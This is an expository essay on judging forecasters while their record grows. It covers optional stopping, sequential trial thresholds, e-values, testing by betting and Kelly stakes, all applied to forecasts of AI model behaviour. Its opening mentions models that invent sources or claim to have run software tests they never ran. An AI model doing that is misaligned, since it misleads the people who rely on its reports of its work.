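# Testing a forecaster continuously as the record grows, with application to predictions of AI model behaviour

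## Forecasting records and why repeated checking misleads

Sequential forecast evaluation means judging a forecaster while its record is still growing. A forecaster is any person, model or procedure that states a probability or a rate before anyone knows the outcome. Weather services and bookmakers are familiar examples. Some forecasters now predict how an AI model will behave once the public starts using it, such as how often it will invent a source or claim to have run a software test that it never ran. OpenAI has made such predictions about its own models. Reliable predictions would let developers learn about faults before release, so people want to know early whether a forecaster deserves trust. The natural way to find out is to check the record each time new results come in.

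Checking a forecasting record repeatedly can mislead, because any long record contains lucky stretches. Someone who checks after every result and announces success at the first good moment will often be reporting luck. An ordinary significance test doesn't prevent this, because its guarantee covers only a single look at a time chosen beforehand. Statisticians have known about this problem for decades and have found several ways around it. The more recent methods (testing by betting, e-values and confidence sequences) let the tester look as often as she likes, but understanding what they fix requires knowing how an ordinary test works.

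### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a developer has a large pool of test prompts, and the previous model misbehaved on 30% of them. The simplest prediction, called the baseline, is that the next model will also misbehave on 30%. A forecaster who can't beat the baseline is of little use. The forecaster in this example has studied how the new model differs from the old one and predicts 20%.

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number, and here a lower number is better. The Brier score is the squared error, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the model misbehaves on a prompt and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster's 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the model misbehaves and 0.2² = 0.04 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, which is −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if the model misbehaves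 and −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if it doesn't.

Both rules are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. If the true probability is π, the expected Brier score is π(1 − p)² + (1 − π)p², which equals (p − π)² + π(1 − π). The second term reflects how unpredictable the event is, and the forecaster cannot change it. The first term is smallest when p = π, so shading a forecast to seem bold or cautious worsens the score on average.

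The two rules can still rank forecasters differently. Suppose a model misbehaves on exactly one of ten prompts. Forecaster A gave misbehaviour a 1% probability on every prompt, and forecaster B gave it 25%. The average Brier score (lower is better) is 0.098 for A and 0.113 for B, so A wins. The average logarithmic score (also lower is better) is 0.47 for A and 0.40 for B, so B wins. The logarithmic rule reverses the result because A's 1% forecast scores 4.6 on the prompt where the model misbehaved. Henzi and Ziegel (2022) warn in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* that such reversals can happen when neither forecaster has the probabilities right. A tester who picks the rule after seeing the results can therefore sometimes determine which forecaster wins.

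A record is the forecaster's predictions with their outcomes, in the order in which the outcomes became known. Choe and Ramdas (2023), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, print a small one: the probabilities that several forecasters gave to a win by the Washington Nationals in each of the seven games of baseball's 2019 World Series. One forecaster is the statistics website FiveThirtyEight, another is the Las Vegas betting odds, and a third is an imaginary fan who always puts the Nationals at 60% or more. The Nationals won games one, two, six and seven. Applying the Brier rule to the printed percentages gives these averages:

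| Forecaster | After 2 games | After 5 games | After 7 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary Nationals fan | 0.090 | 0.334 | 0.274 |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.367 | 0.299 | 0.302 |
| Las Vegas odds | 0.406 | 0.270 | 0.295 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

After two games the fan is ahead of both professionals. After five he is last, and after seven he is ahead of them again, though all three have done worse than someone who says 50% every time. Seven games are too few to show much about who forecasts baseball well. Choe and Ramdas compared the two professionals over 25,165 games from 2010 to 2019 and found that the betting odds were better, but this was clear only from about the 10,000th game on. Anyone who judges forecasters of AI behaviour has only a handful of model releases to go on.

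### One test, one look

A statistical test is meant to distinguish skill from luck. The tester tries to discredit a null hypothesis, which here is that the forecaster is no better than the baseline. In the prompt example, when the model behaves, the baseline scores 0.09 and the forecaster 0.04, a gain of 0.05 for the forecaster. When the model misbehaves, they score 0.49 and 0.64, a loss of 0.15. If the new model's true rate of misbehaviour is π, the forecaster's expected gain is 0.05(1 − π) − 0.15π, or 0.05 − 0.2π, which is positive only if π is below 25%. Under the Brier score, the null hypothesis is therefore that the true rate is at least 25%, the midpoint between the two predictions.

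Now the developer runs the new model on 40 prompts drawn at random from the pool, and it misbehaves on 5. At a true rate of 25% one would expect 10. The p-value is the probability, computed as if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as unfavourable to it as the one that occurred. Here that is the chance of 5 or fewer misbehaviours in 40 tries at 25% each, which is 4.3%. (For true rates above 25% the chance is smaller still, so 25% is the case to check.)

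By convention, a tester rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is 5% or less. This 5% is the false alarm rate, written α, which is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true. Over many uses, it limits how often the procedure passes a forecaster who has no edge to about five times in a hundred. People often misread α, or the p-value itself, as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

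In a real comparison the stated probabilities differ from event to event, so the tester takes the difference in score on each event, averages the differences, and asks whether the average is too far from zero for chance to explain. The simplest such test is the t-test. Econometricians use related tests, the Diebold–Mariano test of 1995 and the Giacomini–White test of 2006, which make some allowance for dependence between successive forecasts. Choe and Ramdas point out that all these methods assume a fixed sample size. The tester must decide how many forecasts to score, score them, and then test once.

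### Looking again

Suppose the model had misbehaved on 6 of the 40 prompts instead of 5. The p-value is then 9.6%, which narrowly misses the 5% threshold. Prompts remain in the pool, so the developer runs another 40 and tests all 80 together. This raises the chance that a forecaster with no edge passes, even though running more prompts seems diligent. About 5% of such forecasters pass at the first look, and some of the rest get lucky in the second batch and pass at the second. For two equally spaced looks, the total is about 8%. It stays below 10% because the second look reuses the first 40 results, so many forecasters who would pass it have already passed the first.

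Following the tutorial *Game-theoretic statistics & sequential anytime-valid inference (SAVI)* (Ramdas, 2025), let P(n) be the p-value computed from the first n results. If the tester fixes n in advance, the chance of a false alarm at n is at most 5%. A tester who keeps collecting results until the p-value is low enough has not fixed n in advance. She stops at the first n for which P(n) is 5% or less, and that n depends on the data. The guarantee doesn't cover it, because she chose it for its low p-value. Statisticians call this optional stopping, and in the 1950s Francis Anscombe called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". Ramdas adds that ordinary confidence intervals fail in the same way. A tester who stops as soon as the interval excludes zero will too often have an interval that misses the true value.

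How bad is it? Armitage, McPherson and Rowe worked out the numbers in 1969, in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gave a table of the same kind to cancer researchers, for a two-sided 5% test on normally distributed measurements with equally spaced looks:

| Looks at the growing data | Chance of at least one false alarm |
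|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| unlimited | 100% |

Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, attributes the same values for 10, 50 and 100 looks to the 1969 paper. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a 2026 review of statistical practice, reports similar false alarm rates, 19.5% by the tenth look and 37.6% by the hundredth, in 20,000 simulated school trials with a look after every ten pupils per group.

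Repeated checking raises the false-alarm rate somewhat less when outcomes are yes/no, as they usually are in forecasting. With one look after each observation, Ludbrook gives a rate of 5.5% for ten looks, 17.1% for fifty and 22.7% for a hundred. A simulation in Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) gave 17.3% at fifty and 26% at 150. The rates are lower partly because the first five looks can't raise an alarm. Even five tosses of a fair coin that all land the same way have a two-sided p-value of 6.25%, which is above the 5% threshold. The problem is therefore smaller for short records, but by fifty looks the error rate is more than three times the nominal 5%.

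To see why the last row of the table is true, suppose a tester checks the record only at 100 results, 10,000, a million, and so on, with each sample a hundred times the size of the one before. At each check after the first, the earlier data make up just 1% of the sample, so the test is nearly independent of the previous ones and has its own 5% chance of a false alarm. If the checks continue forever, a false alarm eventually occurs.

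The exact statement rests on the law of the iterated logarithm, which Robbins (1952) applied to optional stopping in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*. Take independent normal measurements with variance 1 whose true mean is zero, and let S be the sum of the first n. The typical size of S is √n, so the standard test rejects if S exceeds a√n for some constant a. Setting a = 3.09 makes the false alarm rate at any one n about one in a thousand. By the law, for any constant c below 1, S exceeds c√(2n ln ln n) infinitely often as n grows. Since √(2 ln ln n) grows without limit, S will eventually exceed a√n whatever a the statistician picks, and an experimenter who keeps sampling until then can force a rejection of a true hypothesis.

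That day may be far off, because √(2 ln ln n) passes 1.96, the usual two-sided 5% threshold, at around n = 920 but doesn't reach 3.09 until n is around 10⁵¹. The 100% in the last row applies only to a record that grows forever, so the middle rows are the main concern in practice.

Repeated checking can mislead even a more cautious tester. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online product experiments, simulates a tester who stops only when the p-value is low and a sample-size calculator, given the effect observed so far, shows that she already has enough data for 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size). With 10,000 observations, her false alarm rate was still more than double the nominal rate.

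Henzi and Ziegel simulated repeated checking with two forecasters who state probabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. A parameter sets how close the true probability lies to one forecast or the other. At its middle value, the true probability is always halfway between the two forecasts, so neither forecaster has the better expected Brier score. A tester who waits for all 600 forecasts and runs one t-test at the 5% level wrongly finds a difference about 5% of the time. A tester who also looks after 150, 300 and 450 forecasts, and stops if the difference is significant, wrongly finds one 12% of the time. The rate reached 15% in other set-ups in the paper. The increase in false positives depended on the number of looks and hardly at all on the number of forecasts, so a longer record checked the same number of times is no safer.

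### Nobody has to cheat

Robbins told his story with an unscrupulous experimenter and an unwary statistician, then remarked that "the two are often the same person" and that the problem can arise without any intent to deceive. He found little earlier work on it. One exception he cites is a 1940 article on the statistics of extrasensory perception by the mathematician William Feller, who worried that experimenters had stopped the card-guessing at favourable points. A card-guesser is a forecaster, and people who believe in a forecaster tend to stop testing when the results seem to confirm their belief.

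Ludbrook, a surgeon writing for laboratory scientists, says that researchers usually make a rough guess at the number of animals, run the experiment, and find a result that is not quite significant. They then keep adding a few more animals until the p-value reaches 5% or they give up. He writes that they are surprised when he objects. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* describes the same habit among psychologists, who often regard adding participants as a legitimate way to increase power. In a sense they are right about the power, and the habit survives partly because it often leads to true conclusions. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* puts the false alarm rate at 14.3% for a first look at ten observations followed by four more looks, each ten observations later, but also notes that the habit makes real effects easier to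 detect.

A team can let a forecaster's results decide when to test it without meaning to. Suppose the team scores each prediction as the outcome arrives. The early results are mixed, and no one writes them up. After a run of hits, someone says the forecaster seems to be working, and the team computes a p-value and puts it on a slide. No one planned to stop there, but no one would have computed the p-value after a run of misses.

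Henzi and Ziegel describe a less visible form, which also affects past data. Evaluators often try a new method on a small part of the data and go on to the rest only if the results are promising. Suppose that forecasters with no edge each beat the baseline on any given prediction with probability one half. The evaluator scores ten predictions from each and continues only with those who won at least seven, which is about 17% of them. These forecasters make ten more predictions, and the evaluator reports all twenty. On average, they have won 12.4 of the 20, or 62%. A one-sided 5% test on twenty predictions requires 15 wins, which a forecaster with no edge achieves 2.1% of the time. Among the selected forecasters, the figure is 10.6%. Each reported record has exactly twenty predictions, so a reader who isn't told about the dropped forecasters can't detect the selection.

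### Planning the looks

Robbins thought the simplest defence was to insist on a sample size fixed in advance, but that this was often too rigid to use. Pocock's survey of cancer trials suggests he was right. Of 40 investigators who replied, 34 had specified the number of patients beforehand, yet 33 had analysed the results while the trial was still running. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. Medical investigators have a good reason to check results early, since continuing a trial after the answer is clear means giving some patients the worse treatment.

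Medical statisticians therefore allowed repeated looks but set a stricter threshold for each. In a group sequential design, the investigators fix the number of looks before the trial begins and choose thresholds that keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole trial at 5%. Dividing 5% by the number of looks would be safe but stricter than necessary, because successive looks share data. Pocock's thresholds, which account for this overlap, are 2.94% at each of two looks, 1.58% at each of five and 1.06% at each of ten. He illustrates the rule with a lymphoma trial that he analyses as if the investigators had planned five looks. At the last look the p-value was between 1.58% and 5%, and he calls the result interesting but inconclusive.

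The thresholds need not be equal. The textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols* compares several ways to spread the same 5% over five looks:

| Rule | Look 1 | Look 2 | Look 3 | Look 4 | Look 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 1.58% | 1.58% | 1.58% | 1.58% | 1.58% |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 0.0005% | 0.13% | 0.85% | 2.28% | 4.17% |
| Haybittle–Peto | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% |

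The thresholds in the Haybittle–Peto row keep the overall false-positive rate at 5% only approximately. The Haybittle–Peto and O'Brien–Fleming rules make early stopping very hard and leave the final test close to an ordinary one, so a final p-value of 3% still counts as significant. All of the rules require planning for more patients. To detect a difference of half a standard deviation with 90% power, a trial with one look needs 168 patients, while one with ten looks under Pocock's rule has to plan for up to 220, though it may well stop sooner.

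The 5% can be treated as a budget. At each look the tester spends the probability that a false alarm first occurs there. The chapter works through three looks with a one-sided budget of 2.5%. Under Pocock's rule the threshold is 1.1% at every look, and the looks spend 1.10, 0.79 and 0.60 percentage points. The later amounts are smaller because some trials that would raise a false alarm at a later look have already stopped at an earlier one. The O'Brien–Fleming rule spends 0.03, 0.69 and 1.78 points. In the 1980s Lan and DeMets turned this bookkeeping into a method called alpha spending. The investigators choose a curve that fixes how much of the budget they may have used by each stage of the trial, and they can then take looks without planning their number or timing in advance. Ludbrook reports that theoretical statisticians have severely criticised the approach.

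It still requires a planned end. "Each stage of the trial" means a fraction of some planned total, say 60 of 100 patients, and someone has to choose that total. For a forecaster of AI behaviour, the natural times to look are the releases of new models, and nobody knows how many there will be. Suppose the tester plans for five releases, using the O'Brien–Fleming rule, and the developer drops the product line after three. By then the tester has used less than one percentage point of the 5% false alarm rate she allowed, and the rest was reserved for looks that never happen. If there is instead a sixth release, she has already used the full 5%, and any further test on the same record pushes the false alarm rate above it. Starting a new record with a fresh 5% also pushes the overall rate above 5%, if she would have claimed success on either record.

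A total false-positive rate of 5% can be divided among any number of releases. If the threshold is 2.5% at the first release, 1.25% at the second, and keeps halving, the total never exceeds 5%, but the threshold at the tenth release is only about 0.005%. Thresholds proportional to the inverse square of the release number fall more slowly, but the tenth is still only about 0.03%. Both methods are valid but very conservative, mostly because they ignore the overlap in the data between looks, which Pocock's thresholds exploit.

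Late outcomes cause problems in medical trials that carry over to forecasting. Pocock notes that a tumour may take weeks to respond, so he suggests allowing a fixed period, perhaps three months, for each patient's response. More patients enter the trial in the meantime, so when the p-value crosses the significance threshold, some patients are still being treated, and their results could change the conclusion. A tester of AI forecasts can be in the same position if the next model is released before the last one's misbehaviour has been counted.

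Stopping a record at a good moment also exaggerates how good the forecaster is, even if the tester planned every look. In one simulation in *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, with ten planned looks and a true effect of 0.35, the average estimate among trials that reached significance was 0.53. The planned thresholds control the false alarm rate but don't correct this exaggeration. A forecaster who passes at an early release may well be better than the baseline, but probably by less than the estimate from the record.

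Henzi and Ziegel replaced the p-value with the e-value, a measure of evidence that stays valid no matter when the tester stops, so it needs no schedule of checks. They acknowledge that it has less power than a t-test on a sample of fixed size.

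## Measuring evidence by betting against a claim

The e-value that Henzi and Ziegel used in place of the p-value can be understood as the outcome of a bet. A tester who doubts a claim bets against it with play money, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. The more money she makes, the stronger the evidence against the claim.

Suppose a forecaster makes yes/no calls about AI models, such as "the new model will misbehave more often than the old one on this kind of prompt". The null hypothesis is that each call has at most a 50% chance of being right, whatever happened on earlier calls. The tester bets against this hypothesis by betting that the calls will be right. She starts with a wealth of 1. Before anyone knows the outcome of a call, she fixes a stake s, the share of her current wealth to risk on it. A right call multiplies her wealth by 1 + s, and a wrong call by 1 − s.

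Here is what happens if she always stakes half her wealth and the forecaster gets 8 calls out of 10 right, missing the third and the eighth:

| Call | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right? | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Wealth | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.13 | 1.69 | 2.53 | 3.80 | 5.70 | 2.85 | 4.27 | 6.41 |

She ends with 1.5⁸ × 0.5² = 6.4. With a constant stake, the order of hits and misses doesn't affect the final figure.

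An ordinary one-sided test of the same ten calls computes the chance that a coin-flipper would get 8 or more right, which is 56 in 1,024, a p-value of 0.055. The wealth of 6.4 is weaker evidence, since it corresponds to a p-value of 1/6.4, or 0.16. But 0.055 is correct only if the tester had planned to score exactly ten calls. If she had planned to stop at the forecaster's second miss, and that miss came on the tenth call, the p-value would be the chance of at most one miss in the first nine calls, which is 10 in 512, or 0.020. The p-value depends on what she would have done if the results had been different, whereas her wealth is 6.4 under either plan.

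Ramdas and Wang (2024) conclude from examples like this, in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, that a scientist who doesn't know how the collector of a data set decided when to stop may be unable to compute a p-value, but can often still compute an e-value. They add that neither measure is valid if the collector drops the first few failures or reports only the best of several batches.

### E-values, and when they multiply

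If a call has probability q of being right, the expected multiplier on that call is q(1 + s) + (1 − q)(1 − s) = 1 + s(2q − 1), which is at most 1 when q is at most one half.

An e-value is a non-negative number, computed from data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The null hypothesis here allows every q from 0 to 50%, so this condition must hold for each of those values. *Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2019) describes an e-value as a ticket that costs $1 and pays an amount that depends on the data. If the null hypothesis is true, buyers cannot expect to profit, however many tickets they buy. A ticket that pays $20 is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis.

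If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of a payout of 20 or more is at most 1/20. To see why, call that chance c. Since the e-value is never negative, these outcomes alone contribute at least 20c to its expected value. The expected value is at most 1, so c is at most 1/20. The same argument (Markov's inequality) works for any false alarm rate α: the chance of an e-value of 1/α or more is at most α. So 1 divided by an e-value is a valid p-value, though usually a conservative one. But 1 divided by an ordinary p-value is not an e-value, because its expected value under the null hypothesis is infinite, as Ramdas and Wang note. A p-value of 0.05 therefore can't be inverted to get an e-value of 20.

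The tester's wealth after two calls is the product of two multipliers, B₁ and B₂. Whatever happened on the first call, the expected value of B₂ given everything known so far is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. Therefore

E[B₁B₂] = E[B₁ × E(B₂ | B₁)] ≤ E[B₁] ≤ 1,

so the product is also an e-value, and the argument extends to any number of calls. It doesn't require the calls to be independent, or the stakes to be equal. The tester can change the stake after every result as long as she fixes it before the next outcome.

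Ramdas illustrates this freedom with a game in which Leila Wehbe tried to tell espresso poured into milk from milk poured into espresso. The wealth started at 1. The first stake was 20% of it, and she answered wrongly, so the wealth fell to 0.8. The second stake was 40% of what remained, and she was right, so the wealth rose to 1.12. They could continue for as many cups as they liked. He contrasts this with Ronald Fisher's tea-tasting experiment of the 1920s, which used eight cups, four of each kind. Someone guessing had a 1 in 70 chance of sorting them all correctly and a 24% chance of making at most one error, so a skilled taster who made one error would have provided almost no evidence of her skill.

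Multiplying e-values fails if the tester uses the same outcome twice. At a stake of 0.5, counting one call as two gives a multiplier of 2.25 or 0.25. For a coin-flipper the average is 1.25, so the tester would expect to make money from a forecaster with no skill. Averaging is safer because the average of several e-values is always an e-value, even if they all come from the same data. Each has an expected value of at most 1, so their average does too. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, warn that the tester must choose the weights for the average before she sees the data.

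A test martingale is a process that starts at 1, never goes below 0, and has an expected next value equal to its present value, given the past. The tester's wealth is a test martingale if the forecaster is right exactly half the time. If the forecaster is right at most half the time, the expected next value is at most the present one, and statisticians call the process a test supermartingale. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that is an e-value whenever one stops, provided the decision to stop uses only what has happened so far. Every test supermartingale is an e-process.

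Testing certain very broad null hypotheses requires e-processes that are not supermartingales. One such hypothesis is that the outcomes are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Ramdas and colleagues explain that no single sequence of fair bets can make money against all the possibilities this hypothesis allows. The tester can instead play many games at once on the same outcomes, one against each possibility, and report the lowest wealth among them.

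### Why the tester may look after every call

Ville's inequality guarantees that if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. For a false alarm rate of at most 5%, the threshold is 20. The tester can check her wealth after every call, for as long as she likes, and reject the null hypothesis the first time it reaches 20.

The proof takes a few lines:

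1. Pick any number of calls, n. Suppose the tester bets as she planned until her wealth first reaches 1/α, and from then on stakes nothing.
2. A stake of zero is an allowed bet, with a multiplier of exactly 1. Her wealth after n calls is therefore still an e-value, and its expected value is at most 1.
3. If her wealth reached 1/α at any point during the n calls, it has stayed there, so it is at least 1/α at the end.
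4. By the same argument as for the $20 ticket, the probability of this is at most α.
5. The bound is the same for every n, so it also holds for a record that never ends.

The inequality concerns only whether the wealth crosses the threshold, so the highest wealth reached so far is not itself an e-value.

The chance of ever reaching the threshold of 20 can be lower than the upper bound, because wealth can jump past the threshold. Suppose the forecaster flips a coin and the tester's stake is a constant 0.5. In runs that never reach 20, the wealth eventually shrinks towards zero, so the expected value of 1 must come entirely from the runs that do. One right call multiplies the wealth by 1.5, so a run that crosses the threshold lands between 20 and 30. The chance of ever crossing is therefore between 1 in 30 and 1 in 20, or 3.3% to 5%. Ramdas and colleagues call this effect overshoot, and regard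 it as minor in practice.

A valid measure of evidence can still be useless. Koolen and Grünwald (2022), in *Log-optimal anytime-valid E-values*, give the example of a tester who reports the number 1 whatever the data. This number satisfies the definition of an e-value at every moment, but reporting it corresponds to never betting, and the tester has to make bets that could lose to find out whether a forecaster is any good.

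### How much to stake

Suppose that the forecaster's calls are right with probability q, and q is above one half. Since wealth multiplies, its logarithm adds up from call to call. With a constant stake s, the logarithm grows on average by

g(s) = q ln(1 + s) + (1 − q) ln(1 − s)

per call, and over a long record the actual growth per call settles near this average. Setting the derivative to zero gives q/(1 + s) = (1 − q)/(1 − s), so the best stake is s = 2q − 1. This is the Kelly criterion, after John Kelly, who published it in 1956.

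If calls are right 75% of the time, the best stake is 0.5. The log wealth then grows by 0.75 × ln 1.5 + 0.25 × ln 0.5 = 0.131 per call. A wealth of 20 has a logarithm of 3.0, so reaching it takes about 23 calls. The table shows the same calculation for other stakes and other forecasters:

| Stake | Calls to reach 20 if 60% are right | If 75% are right | If 90% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 199 | 66 | 40 |
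| 0.2 | 149 | 37 | 21 |
| 0.5 | wealth shrinks | 23 | 10 |
| 0.8 | wealth shrinks | 78 | 8 |
| 1 | lost at first miss | lost at first miss | lost at first miss |

A stake that is too small slows the test, and one that is too large can hide real skill completely. If a forecaster is right 60% of the time, a tester who keeps staking half her wealth on each call will lose nearly all of it, even though the forecaster is better than a coin. For this reason, some investors stake only half the amount given by the Kelly criterion when they are unsure of their estimates. For a forecaster expected to be right 75% of the time, half the best stake is a quarter of the tester's wealth. The test then needs 31 calls instead of 23, but the tester still makes money if the forecaster turns out to be right only 60% of the time.

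Choosing the stake with the highest expected wealth would probably leave the tester with nothing. With a 75% forecaster, the expected multiplier is 1 + s/2, which is greatest when she stakes everything. After 23 calls, her expected wealth would be about 11,000, but she would have more than eight million if all 23 calls were right, which has a probability of about 1 in 750, and nothing otherwise. After a single miss she would have no money left to bet, so no later success could count as evidence. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm". Maximising the expected logarithm of wealth prevents it, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

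An ordinary significance test is also a bet of this kind. Suppose the tester plans to score 23 calls and reject the null hypothesis if at least 16 are right. A coin-flipper gets that many right 4.7% of the time, and a 75% forecaster does so 80% of the time. The test is equivalent to a bet that pays 20 if at least 16 calls are right and nothing otherwise. For a coin-flipper, the expected payoff is 0.93, which is below 1, so the payoff is a valid e-value. If only 15 calls are right, the tester has nothing left to bet, so she can't continue the test by collecting more calls.

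Being able to look at any time also reduces the test's power over a fixed number of calls. A tester who stakes 0.5 on each call of the same 75% forecaster has a 61% chance of reaching 20 within the 23 calls, compared with 80% power for the ordinary test. By call 35 her chance is 83%. A coin-flipper reaches 20 within 23 calls only 2.5% of the time, so up to that point her test is stricter than it needs to be. The ordinary test is better for someone who knows beforehand that there will be exactly 23 calls and can resist looking early, but few people who follow a forecaster's record are in that position.

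### Betting without knowing the forecaster's skill

The Kelly stake depends on q, which the tester doesn't know. One solution is to divide the money into several pots, use a different stake for each, and never move money between them. The total is an average of e-values, so it is still a valid e-value. With equal pots at stakes of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the record of 8 right out of 10 multiplies the pots by 2.8, 6.4 and 4.4, for an average of 4.5.

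The total is always at least a third of what the best of the three stakes would have earned alone. With a forecaster that is right 75% of the time, making up a factor of three takes about eight extra calls, but splitting the money protects the tester against a bad guess at the right stake. The pot at 0.2 grows if the forecaster is right 60% of the time, and the pot at 0.8 grows quickly if it is right 90% of the time. In the long run the best pot holds nearly all the money, so the total grows at that pot's rate. Even a pot that stakes everything would do little harm, since the tester could lose only the share she put in it.

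She can also spread her money equally over all stakes between 0 and 1. The same ten calls then give a wealth of 4.0, less than the 6.4 from a stake of 0.5, which happened to suit the record. If she had chosen 0.5 after seeing the ten results, the 6.4 would be worthless as evidence.

Another approach is to estimate q from the record so far and stake accordingly on the next call. Ramdas and colleagues call this the plug-in method and trace it to Abraham Wald, who mentioned it in passing in 1947. Using the raw success rate as the estimate is risky, because after three right calls out of three it is 100% and the tester would stake everything on the fourth. She can avoid this by smoothing the estimate slightly. If she adds one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to the record, her estimate after three hits is 4/5 and her stake is 0.6. If the estimate falls below one half, she stakes nothing,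 because the null hypothesis allows forecasters who are worse than a coin flip, so betting on their misses would not be a fair test of it.

### From Ville to Safe Testing

Ville published his inequality in 1939 as a result about gamblers. It showed that a player who starts with one unit has little chance of winning a casino's entire capital. He wanted to expose flaws in Richard von Mises' theory of probability, and did so by constructing betting strategies that make a gambler infinitely rich if a sequence of outcomes violates a law of probability. Ramdas and Wang point out that he had no interest in statistical testing.

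Wald brought the idea into statistics in the 1940s with his sequential test, which tracks the likelihood ratio, the probability of the observed data under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. This ratio equals the tester's wealth. For example, a stake of 0.5 corresponds to the alternative hypothesis that 75% of calls are right, and for 8 right out of 10 the likelihood ratio against a fair coin is (0.75⁸ × 0.25²)/0.5¹⁰ = 6.4. Koolen and Grünwald show that when both hypotheses are this specific, no other bet has a higher expected growth rate under any stopping rule. Unlike the betting version, Wald's test fixed the stopping rule beforehand and could end by accepting the null hypothesis.

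Herbert Robbins, who had described the problem of optional stopping in 1952, came closest to the modern view. From the late 1960s, he and his colleagues developed tests that never have to accept the null hypothesis and will eventually detect any real effect. They also introduced confidence sequences, series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true value. Ramdas and colleagues say that these ideas "occupied only a small niche" until about 2017.

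Several groups revived the betting approach between 2018 and 2020. In March 2019, Glenn Shafer posted *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication*, later published as "Testing by betting". He argued that p-values are too complicated to communicate to a wide audience and proposed replacing them with the outcomes of bets. In June, Grünwald and colleagues followed with *Safe Testing*, which focuses on a situation that p-values handle badly, in which one team's promising but inconclusive study persuades another team to run a second. If each team reports an e-value, anyone can combine the evidence by multiplying the two. In December, Vladimir Vovk and Ruodu Wang proved that the best general way to convert an e-value into a p-value is to take its inverse, and that averaging is essentially the only sensible symmetric way to combine e-values whose dependence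 is unknown.

The groups used different names for the same thing until five of the researchers (Grünwald, Ramdas, Shafer, Vovk and Wang) settled on "e-value" in a video call in 2020. The rejected candidates included s-value for "safe", b-value for "bet" and m-value for "martingale". The choice has caused some confusion because the term has other meanings in other fields. Biologists already used "E-value" for a score in the BLAST sequence-search software, where small values indicate a good match. Epidemiologists use it for a measure of how much hidden confounding would be needed to explain away an association.

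Shafer returns to the argument in *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (2026). In conventional terms, an honest account of a search for significant results requires a complete strategy, including what the researcher would have tried next if the first test had come out differently. Hardly anyone can provide this. A bettor doesn't need a complete strategy and can change direction whenever she likes, as long as she places each bet before looking at the outcome and risks only what her previous bets have left her. Shafer also thinks betting language is more honest about luck, because everyone knows that a gambler can win by accident.

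### Do Bayesians need to worry about stopping?

Many Bayesian statisticians think optional stopping was never a problem for them. Their usual measure of evidence is the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under the alternative hypothesis divided by their probability under the null hypothesis. If a hypothesis allows many values of an unknown quantity, the statistician averages the probability of the data over those values, using weights called a prior distribution. She multiplies the odds she gave the alternative beforehand by the Bayes factor to get her odds after seeing the data.

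Bayesians have defended this position in several ways. Dennis Lindley and Leonard Savage observed that, for someone whose prior expresses her actual beliefs, the final odds depend only on the data and not on the plan for stopping. Jeffrey Rouder made a related case by simulation in a 2014 paper subtitled "No problem for Bayesians". He generated 20,000 data sets from a null hypothesis that the true mean was zero, and another 20,000 from an alternative, drawing a new true mean from the prior each time. He then checked whether the odds were accurate. Among data sets with odds of 3.5 to 1 in favour of one hypothesis, for instance, that hypothesis should have produced 3.5 times as many as the other. It had, even when he stopped each simulation as soon as the odds reached 10 to 1 either way, with a limit of 25 observations.

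In 1963 Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Savage made a different argument, that if the null hypothesis specifies a single probability for every outcome, the chance under that hypothesis that the Bayes factor against it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This is Ville's inequality again. Such a Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio with an averaged numerator, or in betting terms the combined wealth from money divided among many stakes. The 4.0 that the tester earned by spreading her money equally over all stakes is also the Bayes factor for "right more than half the time, all such rates equally likely" against "right exactly half the time".

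De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, accept these results but dispute how widely they apply. Rouder's check draws the true effect from the prior, which makes sense if the prior is a real belief. But most researchers use a default prior, chosen for mathematical convenience, and wouldn't bet on it. De Heide and Grünwald tested this on colleagues, using a standard prior for a coin's bias. Under this prior, a coin that almost always lands the same way is about ten times as probable as one that is within a percentage point of fair. Anyone who believed it should accept a gamble that wins 11 cents if the coin almost always lands the same way and loses a dollar if it is nearly fair. Most of the Bayesians they asked refused, though all of them were willing to use the prior for testing.

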